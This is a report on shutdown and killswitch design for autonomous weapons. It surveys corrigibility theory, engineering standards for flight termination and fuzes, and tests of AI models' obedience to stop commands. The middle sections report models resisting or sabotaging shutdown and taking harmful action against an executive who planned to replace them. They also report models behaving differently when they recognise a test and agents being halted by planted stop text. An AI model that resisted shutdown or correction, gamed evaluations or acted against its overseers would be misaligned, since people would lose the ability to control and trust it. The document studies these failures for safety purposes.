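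In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already raised a deeper objection, that an agent can be uncertain about the wrong thing. They imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would be willing to learn more about drugs, but they would still expect it to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. The off-switch game partly answers this, because the agent treats a press of the switch as evidence that the whole action is bad. But that works only if the agent's starting beliefs allow that the whole action could be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information in their model. With other sources, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

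### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong studied the narrower problem of how repeated stops affect an agent that is still learning. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the trip earns nothing. The average reward for fetching falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, though nobody intended the shutdowns to teach it that.

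"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the total future reward of each action. After every step, it updates its estimate by adding the reward just received to the estimated value of the best action available next. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced that action.

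A small example adapted from their proof shows the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning. An agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying put, or 1 per step on a route where people sometimes interrupt it. An interrupted step earns 0, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the route is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, and staying put is worth 1.8. If people interrupt the agent's second step at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value, so the agent stays put, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning values each step as if the agent will take the best action next, even when people interrupt it, so it learns the value of 2 and the agent keeps using the route.

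Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that plain Sarsa isn't, though a small change to Sarsa's update rule makes it safely interruptible too. They also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. They offered this result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. To try every action, the agent must sometimes ignore the button while it learns, and its chance of obeying must rise slowly towards 100%. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, after a million steps the agent would still have about a 7% chance of ignoring the button at any step when someone is pressing it. Riedl and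 Harrison object that developers have to find a workable schedule by experiment. Ignored presses are harmless in a simulator, though, and Orseau and Armstrong note that developers can avoid the issue by finishing the training before they allow any interruptions.

A bigger gap is that Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-gradient methods can easily be made safe. Developers often train robots and language models with these methods, which adjust the network directly towards actions that earned more reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes both policy gradient and Sarsa as unsafe without modification.

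The theorem also assumes that the interruption works. It covers what the agent learns from being stopped, but not failures such as a broken receiver or a jammed link.

### Utility indifference and its side effects

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it misbehaved. A capable AI could respond by taking control of the detonator, so he considered making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

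Soares and colleagues turned the idea into a test with five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button. It shouldn't prevent or cause a press. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should do its job.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to set. If the job is worth 10 points and shutting down earns 4, the agent loses 6 whenever someone presses the shutdown button, so it will give up some points to prevent that. If shutting down earns 15, the agent gains by provoking a press, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to get one. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but it becomes too small if the job's value rises to 12.

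Utility indifference adjusts the payment automatically:

score after a press = shutdown score + (expected job score without a press − expected shutdown score with one)

The bracket makes the two cases equal on average, whatever the agent does beforehand. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when it observes the press and won't give up any of its job score just to make a press more or less likely.

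They also showed how the scheme goes wrong. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected job score without a press would be 10, and the adjustment would give the agent the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it expects 10 with the arm and only 5 without it.

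The other failure, which matters more for weapons, is that an indifferent agent won't accept even the slightest loss to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery and won't make even a tiny effort to ensure the machines obey a stop command. A planning agent of this kind that directed a group of Plovers would have no reason to maintain their stop receivers.

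Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem, but that the agent's neglect of the switch would be harder to fix. In response, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that it claims meet all five requirements and a sixth. But it also describes a case in which an agent meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than one would like, which suggests the requirements are incomplete.

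### Thornley's theorems and his remedy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems show that fairly ordinary assumptions about rational choice conflict with these requirements.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the assumptions, including that the agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. The agent also plans by working backwards from the end and obeys a weakened form of the independence axiom, a standard rule for comparing gambles. Such an agent acts on its overall ranking of the gambles that its actions lead to. It prevents shutdown if it expects to do more good by running, and causes shutdown if it expects to do better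 switched off. It leaves the button alone only when the options are tied, and a small change can break a tie. Thornley also proves that the more an agent values the distant future, the more it will give up to control the button.

Thornley's remedy is to give up the idea that an agent must be able to rank everything. Developers would train it to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It could rank one 40-minute mission above another, but would have no preference between a 40-minute mission and one that someone cut short after 10 minutes. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises its expected score while ignoring how likely each length is.

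Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Option | Score if stopped at 10 minutes | Score if it runs 40 minutes | Ordinary expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 (chance 50%) | 8 (chance 50%) | 5 |
| Spend effort blocking the switch | 1 (chance 10%) | 7 (chance 90%) | 6.4 |

An ordinary agent blocks the switch because 6.4 is higher than 5. Thornley's agent compares the columns separately. It leaves the switch alone because blocking loses it a point at either mission length, and it gives no weight to the better odds of a long mission.

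The guarantee holds only if blocking the switch puts the agent at some disadvantage. Otherwise the columns would tie and the agent could choose either way. Blocking a switch usually takes some time or energy, so this is probably a mild assumption, though an agent might block one by accident while doing something useful. Because the agent ignores the odds of a long run, it also has no reason to repair a broken switch, so people would have to do the repairs. The theorem assumes that the agent already has these unusual preferences, and someone still has to train a network to have them.

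### Nayebi's ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) splits the agent's score into five ranked parts. From highest to lowest, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that doing the task well can't make up for failing to wait for approval.

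If the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, one set of weights that meets his conditions is 43 for approval, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for reversibility and 1 for the task. Waiting then scores +43 on approval and acting without approval scores −43, a difference of 86. The agent could gain at most 85 from the other three terms combined by acting, so it waits.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits when waiting is possible, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when both sides have private information, giving the human more of it can make an agent less inclined to wait. Nayebi's result removes this weakness, because the agent waits regardless of what either side knows. That is a serious drawback for the Plover, whose buyers want it to keep attacking when jamming makes it impossible to ask.

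Nayebi extends the result to many decisions and to objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. His abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible history. An average over test cases can't establish that limit, just as thousands of successful stops can't show that a model will stop in a scene the trials left out.

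The conditions are also much tighter than they look. The safety margins between the weights must exceed a term that grows as the agent values the future more. Algebra on the published inequalities shows that they can all hold only if the agent values each round at less than a ninth of the one before. The upper limit on the chance of failure then grows at least ninefold with each round. Over ten rounds, the limit is more than 400 million times the ratio of the error to the safety margins. So the theorem guarantees very little about an agent that plans ahead or makes many decisions.

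Nayebi also proved that no procedure can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, one can imagine an agent that misbehaves if that program finishes running and not otherwise. A procedure that could decide whether each such agent misbehaves could also decide whether each program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do. Nayebi instead proposes checking a limited number of steps, which he proves is feasible. His result also leaves room for proofs about particular designs, such as the four-row table for the gate.

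He says that extending the measure of irreversible effects to robot control, where movements vary continuously, is unfinished work. His suggestions for building the five parts are for language models.

### From an ideal agent to a trained network

Most of these theorems start from an agent that already has a certain score or set of preferences. Training doesn't install either one directly, and many different networks can do equally well on the same training examples. Developers could train a network with Nayebi's weights, see it wait for approval in every trial, and still have a network that acts without approval in an unfamiliar scene. The toy network that subtracted 6 for a stop also met all of its training requirements.

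Orseau and Armstrong come closer to practice because they analysed learning rules that people use. But their proof for Q-learning covers only a table with one entry for every action in every situation. No table can list every picture a camera might take, and the proof does not cover a network that estimates the entries instead.

Much of this does not apply to the Plover's vision network. Soares and colleagues call it "straightforward" to program simple agents to shut down at the press of a button. They think the difficulty arises when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the people in charge. A network that draws boxes around vehicles doesn't consider such things. If its developers trained it on labelled pictures, training never rewarded it for finishing a dive, so it had no reward to lose by being stopped. Making it uncertain about human wishes would therefore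 be unnecessary.

Freezing the network before use removes another way for it to develop resistance to being stopped. Riedl and Harrison trained a simulated agent for 10,000 trials on a grid where it earned 10 points per step in one square and lost a point per step elsewhere. Without interruptions it scored 9,967 in a trial. When a simulated human began pressing the button only after training had ended, the score fell to 5,655, but the agent never disabled the button, although it had an action that would have done so. This was a tiny world and a simple learner, but larger frozen networks can't learn anything new from being stopped either.

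Safe interruptibility matters if developers train the steering by trial and error. Suppose a simulator rewards hits, and simulated operators call off some of the dives. Dives from behind a ridge, where the hill blocks the radio, would be stopped less often and earn more reward. Training could then favour those approaches, and the finished Plover would tend to attack from places where its operator can't reach it. It could learn this habit without any concept of a switch, and would keep it after its weights are frozen. Deleting the interrupted dives from the training data may not help, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce another bias. A simpler precaution is to leave stop commands out of the steering network's training and let the autopilot act on them.

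The off-switch game and the work on corrigibility apply more directly to language models that plan missions or direct other machines, because such a model can weigh a stop command against its task and may control software that the stop channel needs. None of the theorems proves that a particular trained model will comply, so developers have to test whether it will.

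## How often AI models have obeyed stop commands in tests

Since at least 2025, researchers have tested whether AI models obey stop commands, mostly using language models working as agents. A program lets the model issue commands to a computer and returns the results, so the model can carry out a long task by itself.

### Palisade Research's shutdown tests

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer would shut down, which would leave the set unfinished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

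In those runs, nobody had told o3 to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without the instruction. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even when the researchers specified that the instruction applied to an unfinished task.

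The researchers couldn't explain two other results. Moving the shutdown instruction into the developer's standing instructions made interference more common, even though OpenAI trains its models to give those instructions priority over a user's message. Setting o4-mini to reason for longer more than doubled its rate of interference.

Palisade later extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs when nothing told them to comply. An instruction to comply cut the resistance rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stating that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and giving it priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%. Even 2% is twenty times the one-in-a-thousand failure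 rate that an army might accept. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives a peak of 97% for models explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, presumably because the instruction was worded or placed differently.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this was a single task in which nobody could come to harm, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance. It suggests reading the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair as a claim about how common resistance is, but an army would still have to find out whether the model it had bought would resist.

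### The dispute over conflicting instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more mundane explanation, that the models had received conflicting orders. The user had told them to allow the shutdown but also to finish the problems, and they couldn't do both. DeepMind rebuilt the test and made the instructions clearer step by step. It also used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model's very next action triggered the shutdown. Trying to hand in the answers early counted as a failure.

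| Model | What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | nothing | 1,000 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | it may happen, and the model must allow it | 1,000 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | it takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 1,000 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the same, and a newer model will replace this one | 1,000 | 100% |
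| o3 and o4-mini | either of the last two | 500 | 100% |

All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers, even under the original instructions. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. The threat of replacement should have brought out any drive to survive, but it didn't. Google DeepMind therefore classes the behaviour as an accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to an outcome nobody intended.

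A commenter on Palisade's original post suspected that the models interfered with shutdown because they had earned points in training for solving problems. The commenter rewrote the instructions to say that, after a shutdown notice, only the shutdown would earn points. Interference fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini, and to 1 in 100 for codex-mini. These rates may slightly overstate how well the new wording works, since the commenter had tuned it on two of the three models.

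Palisade replied that it agrees the models were mostly trying to complete a task, and that it had never claimed a general survival motive (although the 2025 post did consider one, after a warning that the model would "never run again" increased resistance). It disagrees about how much the fix proves. Some of the models Palisade tested still resisted when shutdown had priority over every other instruction, and Palisade argues that once a behaviour is known, someone can usually find a wording that removes it. Google DeepMind partly concedes this. It found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own in its version of the test, and it warns that resistance could reappear if the setting changed.

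People still disagree about whether a clear instruction removes the problem or only hides it. In the discussion under *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, one critic argued that the models had worked out that being switched off would stop them finishing, which is the reasoning behind Russell's remark about fetching coffee. The critic thought the explicit order merely outweighed this reasoning, which training on longer tasks would strengthen. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that developers can manage the problem if a plain order reliably takes priority, and that a model with long-term goals nobody gave it is the greater danger.

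Another commenter raised an Anthropic experiment that is harder to explain by clashing orders. It placed models in a simulated company that planned to replace them. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models took harmful action against the executive responsible in 79 to 96% of runs. Most of the models still did so in a version that gave them no goal and told them that their replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic said it was unclear how much a wish for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup each contributed. DeepMind's explanation fits Palisade's maths test well, but it probably doesn't cover every case.

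For a killswitch, why a model disobeys matters less than how much its obedience depends on the wording of its instructions. Someone has to write those instructions before the mission and foresee how a stop command might conflict with them, because an operator with 20 seconds left can't rewrite them.

### A robot with a stop button

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a shutdown test in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. The model could see a large red shutdown button through the robot's camera. When a person pressed the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Palisade Research reported on X that an explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the simulated figure to 2 in 100.

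With 3 failures in only 10 trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% at 95% confidence. The result also depended on the shutdown running through software that the model could change. The software check on the Plover's vision computer would have the same weakness if the vision software ran with administrator rights.

### Newer models

The models in those maths tests are now old. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts shutdown requests into existing test tasks and records of real work, at different points and in different scenarios. The paper applies this method to seven models and three datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases in every setting. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

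These scores are much better than o3's, though a 0.3% failure rate would still mean three failures in a thousand. Some agents carried on even after verifying that the request came from someone with authority, and their reasons included unfinished work. When the researchers removed the procedure for verifying requests, Qwen's failure rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%.

*ShutdownMod* also reports the opposite error. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases when the data it was working on contained a planted shutdown request. An enemy who could get such a model to read a shutdown request could therefore often stop it.

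A related test, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), measures whether an agent halts without any command when it finds that a task can't properly go ahead. GPT-6 Astra halted correctly in 23% of such cases, and in 79% when its instructions counted a justified halt as finishing the job. But its accuracy on tasks that it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%, and 12 of the 13 agents still halted correctly less than half the time. If a military planning model missed such cases, a person would have to notice the mistake and send the stop command.

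Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Six days after OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it amended the alignment section to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That caution applies equally to a low score for shutdown failures.

### Stopping an agent through text it reads

Someone who wants to stop an AI agent may not have access to the instructions its owner gave it. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) measured how well agents can be stopped without that access. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents harmful tasks and places a stop text on the second page they visit. It has 550 attack prompts across eight kinds of harm.

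The best method was a text written to make the model conclude that its task was illegitimate. Among agents that hadn't already refused the task, it halted an average of 47.1% before they did any harm. A blunt command to halt stopped 46.3%, and a legal warning stopped 22.6%. In the most favourable combination of model and setup, the best text halted 98% of agents. When the agents' owners had told them to ignore such messages, the same text halted 16.4% and the blunt command 7.7%.

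Lee and colleagues ensured that every agent that got far enough received the text, so the figures don't account for messages that never arrive. Each figure comes from a single set of runs, so small differences may mean little. But the gap between models is too large to dismiss. Averaged over the methods, the texts halted 46.2% of agents running on GPT-5.2 and 8.9% of those running on Gemma 4.

The texts also stopped agents that were doing legitimate work. An agent using GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of its harmless tasks without a stop text, 22% with the best text, and less than 1% with the blunt command. An agent can refuse such a text, and whether it does depends on its training and its owner's instructions. An enemy would presumably instruct its agent to refuse.

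### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 test runs as tests and complies in all of them, but fails to comply in 5 of the other 100. The testers see a failure rate of 0.5%. In real use, where there are no tests to recognise, the rate is 5%, ten times higher. More such test runs would only make the testers more confident in the wrong number. Unrepresentative trial dives cause the same problem, but here the model's own output depends on whether the scene looks like a trial.

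Shutdown tests show signs of this. Lee and colleagues mention that audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found evidence that it recognised shutdown scenarios as tests without writing so in its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning therefore won't always reveal whether it has recognised a test. Schlatter and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that models showed more self-preserving behaviour when their reasoning described the situation as real. If so, a good score in an obvious test would overstate how reliably a model obeys stop commands in real use.

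A model's score can also look worse than it should if the model recognises that it is being tested. In DeepMind's version of the maths test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. Among the smaller number of failures after an advance warning, the share was 89%. One of the researchers compared the setup to an escape room, where a voice saying that the game will end if you take the key sounds like part of the game. The model might have complied in some of those runs if the notice had looked genuine.

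Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* accepts that behavioural tests mostly show that a model can do something under certain conditions, and that a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. More realistic tests should help. *ShutdownMod* found that tests built from real conversations between developers and coding agents were harder for models to recognise than tests made from standard benchmarks. Models could still recognise them, though, and a newer model may pick up clues that an older one missed.

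### What carries over to weapons

None of these experiments involved a weapon. The Plover's vision network doesn't read instructions or solve maths problems as the tested models did, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often it would fail to obey a stop command. Its developers would have to count failures in their own trial dives.

The results bear more directly on a language model that assigns targets or directs drones. The conflict that DeepMind identified would be routine there, because an order to cease an attack nearly always arrives before the attack is finished. DeepMind's scores for shutdowns during a task therefore matter much more than its perfect scores for shutdowns afterward. Such a model's instructions would benefit from clear priorities and a way to verify who sent an order, since both made a large difference in the tests.

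The number of weapons each request covers matters too. If a commander can stop 200 Plovers only by asking the planning model to recall them, a single failure to comply leaves all 200 attacking. At a failure rate of 0.3%, that would happen about once in 330 recalls.

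## Stop mechanisms built apart from the model

Engineers have long built ways to stop rockets, shells, factory machines and aircraft. They usually put the stop in separate equipment, so that it works whether or not the machine's main controller responds. The Plover's designers could copy much of this equipment, but most of it was designed to protect people at a test range, at the launcher or on a factory floor, not people near the target.

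### Flight termination systems

A flight termination system ends the flight of a rocket, missile or drone on command or when the vehicle exceeds set limits. American test ranges share a rulebook for these systems, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), or RCC 319.

*Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* lists the parts of the destruct system on each of the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. Two antennas picked up the radio command and two receivers decoded it. A safe-and-arm device kept the detonators from setting off the charges until launch controllers armed it. After a destruct command, the charges cut the booster's casing open along 70% of its length. A solid-fuel motor needs pressure inside its casing to produce thrust, so the cut ended powered flight. On a liquid-fuelled vehicle, closing the fuel valves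 may be enough to end powered flight.

Under RCC 319, the receiver must get a valid arm command before it accepts a terminate command, and termination can't be undone once it begins. The receiver's output goes directly to the arming devices, without passing through the flight computer. The system's two redundant halves have separate power sources, and a failure elsewhere on the vehicle must not keep the system from working.

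For drones with an autopilot, the Range Commanders Council comes close to defining a killswitch that can't be overridden. The drone needs a termination path that is independent of its ordinary control link. The ordinary link must also be able to end the flight as a backup, but it must not be able to override the independent path or make it fail. The drone's crew can't override the independent path either. Range safety staff operate the consoles, and the team flying the drone needs their approval to activate the system.

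The standard notes that, for aircraft, moving the control surfaces to make the vehicle fall out of controlled flight may be better than using explosives. A Plover could do this by forcing its fins hard over. That would bring it down short of the target if it still had enough height, but would help only if nobody was underneath.

RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the same figure for commercial launches in an earlier rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), and its current rule, 14 CFR Part 450, keeps it for "highly reliable" flight safety systems. According to FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025), an operator that relies on aborting the flight for safety needs a highly reliable system if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average among people outside the controlled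 area. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a system of reduced reliability is enough. A Plover that dived at the wrong vehicle in a town would probably hurt someone far more often than once in a hundred such failures, so by the FAA's threshold it would need a highly reliable system.

A tester would need 2,995 trials without a failure to support a claim of 0.999 reliability at 95% confidence, and nobody destroys that many boosters in testing. The Range Commanders Council considers the requirement met if the project follows the standard's design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight. For example, components have to work after vibration twice as strong as the strongest they are expected to meet. The 0.999 figure is therefore a prediction that depends on engineers having foreseen how the system might fail.

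Flight termination systems also work in favorable conditions. The command signal must arrive at least 12 decibels above the minimum the receiver needs, or about 16 times the power, across 95% of the directions around the vehicle. A test range can meet that requirement because it has large transmitters and nobody is jamming the signal. Test missiles often carry the termination equipment in the space meant for the warhead, and combat versions usually leave it out. Flight termination shows that a reliable radio stop for a missile is possible, but it provides little evidence of how well one would work in combat.

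### Two channels and their shared failures

RCC 319 generally forbids designs in which a single failure could disable the flight termination system, so designers duplicate most of its parts. A second channel helps more if it fails independently of the first.

Suppose each of two channels fails to deliver a stop once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million uses. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of switches. These shared failures happen with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 times in a million. The other 95% can still coincide by chance, with probability (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.9 times in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the rate for independent failures.

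| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail, per million uses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |

A third channel hardly helps if the 5% of shared failures disable all three, because the failure rate stays at about 50 in a million. If the channels failed independently, the rate would fall to one in a billion. Reducing the shared causes of failure lowers the rate much more than adding another channel.

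RCC 319 calls for duplicate parts with structural, electrical and mechanical separation, if possible mounted in different orientations so that one shock is less likely to break both. But some causes that could make both parts fail are hard to foresee. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, recalls certified components that failed because someone had marked them "pass". An inspector who marked both duplicate parts in the same way could disable both.

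Designers also have to decide whether either channel can stop the weapon alone or both must agree. If each channel triggers a false stop in 1% of flights and the channels fail independently, false stops occur in about 2% of flights when either can act alone, but in only 1 in 10,000 flights when both must agree. However, requiring agreement lets a failure in either channel block a real stop. If each channel misses a real stop once in 1,000 uses, the weapon fails to stop about twice in 1,000 uses, instead of once in a million when either channel can act alone.

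The Range Commanders Council lets designers connect a vehicle's two receivers so that, if the command signal is lost, neither terminates the flight until both have detected a failure. This logic must not interfere with a deliberate terminate command. The Plover could use the same arrangement to reduce false stops, because a crew that loses one attack in 50 to them may well disconnect the killswitch.

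### Autonomous flight termination

In an autonomous flight termination system, a computer on the vehicle compares position and speed with limits that safety staff loaded before launch, and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks one. If the predicted point of impact crosses a line on the map, for instance, the computer fires the destruct charges without a human command. SpaceX has flown its Falcon 9 rocket with such a system since 2017.

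Ranges trust software with an irreversible decision because the software is small, follows written rules, has passed extensive checks and runs separately from the flight computer. It is harder to establish what a neural network will do.

The termination rules use quantities that sensors can measure, such as position and speed, and RCC 319 requires every software requirement to be unambiguous and verifiable. "Terminate if the predicted impact point is east of this line" meets that standard, but "Attack only armoured vehicles" doesn't, because nobody can define an armoured vehicle in terms of pixels.

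The standard also discourages extra features. Unless the developers partition the computer so that its programs can't interfere with one another, everything on it counts as safety-critical and needs the full set of checks. The software may use at most 90% of its processing time, even at peak load. It should have no human interface on board, and it must not restart while in a hazardous state. It must also confirm that its critical memory is uncorrupted before flight mode begins.

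One rule requires two or more independent actions to enter a dangerous state but only one to return to a safe state. This would suit the Plover, whose operator might have to mark a target and then confirm the attack, but could stop the attack with one press.

The Range Commanders Council is cautious even about this software. Its standard lets an autonomous system replace the command system only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The autonomous system must have at least two independent sources of tracking data, with no gap longer than three seconds. The standard also suggests adding a separate circuit that ends the flight if the processors stop working.

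If engineers can list a chip's output for every combination of inputs and internal states, the standard recommends treating the chip under a hardware standard instead of the software rules. Its example is a custom chip that passes a processor's command to the safe-and-arm device. The Plover's gate, with its four-row table, would qualify, but the Plover's vision network wouldn't.

This is consistent with Butler and Finelli's warning about ordinary software, which concerned failure rates of around one in a billion. A termination system has to meet a rate of one in 1,000, which small, rule-based software can plausibly reach.

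### Starship's first flight

A stop mechanism can fail even when its software issues the command. SpaceX's Starship rocket made its first full flight from Texas on 20 April 2023. Several engines failed, fires cut the main computer's connection to most of the booster's engines, and the vehicle began to tumble. The autonomous termination system issued a destruct command. SpaceX reported that all the detonators fired as expected, but the vehicle broke up later than it should have, after a delay that Elon Musk put at about 40 seconds.

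Only the last of the stop's five steps failed. The charges went off but didn't open the tanks enough to destroy the vehicle promptly. SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the second flight, which took place that November.

A test that only checked for the right voltage at the fuze of the Plover would miss this kind of fault. The Plover's entire dive lasts twenty seconds, so a stop that took forty would be useless. The Plover's designers would have to send stop commands to real aircraft in real dives, and check that the warhead can no longer detonate and that the aircraft climbs.

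### Fuzes

Unlike a flight termination system, which has to end a flight, the safety part of a fuze has to keep the warhead from going off by accident. Redington explains that most fuzes of the First World War and earlier had one safety mechanism and that their warheads were prone to this. Designers of Second World War fuzes introduced the rule that arming must depend on two independent environments, meaning physical conditions such as launch acceleration or spin. Dropping a shell jolts it but doesn't spin it, so a fuze that needs both acceleration and spin won't arm.

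The US military standard for fuzes is MIL-STD-1316, *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017), now in its sixth revision. Redington gives the standard's limits for munitions fired from a tube.

| Phase | Highest acceptable chance of accidental arming |
|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Between launch and leaving the tube | 1 in 10,000 |
| Between leaving the tube and safe separation | 1 in 1,000 |

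Safe separation is the point at which the munition is far enough away not to endanger the people who fired it. The previous revision, *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires the fuze's safety failure rate to be calculated only up to that point, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. The limit of a one-in-a-million chance of accidental arming applies only before launch. Redington lists the same limit for the fuze accidentally setting off the warhead, which applies until the munition has left the tube. The standard sets no such limit on failing to stop an armed weapon near its target.

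Engineers calculate these rates rather than testing millions of fuzes. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident, and work out the overall probability from the probabilities of the parts. Redington describes a shortcut for software. If a reliable barrier stands between the software and the explosive, the analyst can assume that the software always fails. The chance of an accident then equals the barrier's failure rate. If that rate is acceptable, the analyst doesn't have to examine the software.

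The best available argument for the gate is that it limits how often the Plover fires after a stop, however poor the vision network is. The Plover's designers could assume that the network always outputs "fire", even after a stop. If the gate fails once in 100,000 stops, the Plover still fires after at most one stop in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the network can't affect the gate.

The fuze standards support that assumption. In *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, a preview of the current revision, Janow (2012) explained that safety features must be functionally isolated from the rest of the munition. Any component that enables a safety feature and can't be isolated counts as part of the fuze and must meet the whole standard, even if it is software. If a Plover's vision computer could arm the warhead, the network would fall under these rules.

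A learned model would have great difficulty meeting the Department of Defense's requirements for chips in safety features. The *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012), or JOTP-051, covers chips from simple logic to microcontrollers. It kept the requirements of a 2011 manual, which Hughes presented to fuze engineers in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (2011). Each safety feature must use the least complex chip that can practically do the job, and the chip must not be reprogrammable. If all the safety features use logic chips, at least two must use dissimilar kinds, to reduce the chance that a single cause makes them all fail. Engineers must document every function inside a chip, including the ones they don't use. They should also apply power as late as practical, since an electronic safe-and-arm device without power is safe.

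A vision network is complex, its developers will want to update it, and nobody can document what each of its parameters does. Under JOTP-051, these traits make it a very poor candidate for any part that keeps the warhead from arming, though the document doesn't prevent an army from using it to steer.

Janow also described a safeguard against switches sticking closed, a weakness of the simple gate. An electronic fuze of this type needs at least three switches in the path of the firing energy, including a dynamic switch, which passes energy only while a signal keeps opening and closing it, typically thousands of times a second. If the dynamic switch sticks in either position, the energy stops.

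### Preventing arming and reversing it

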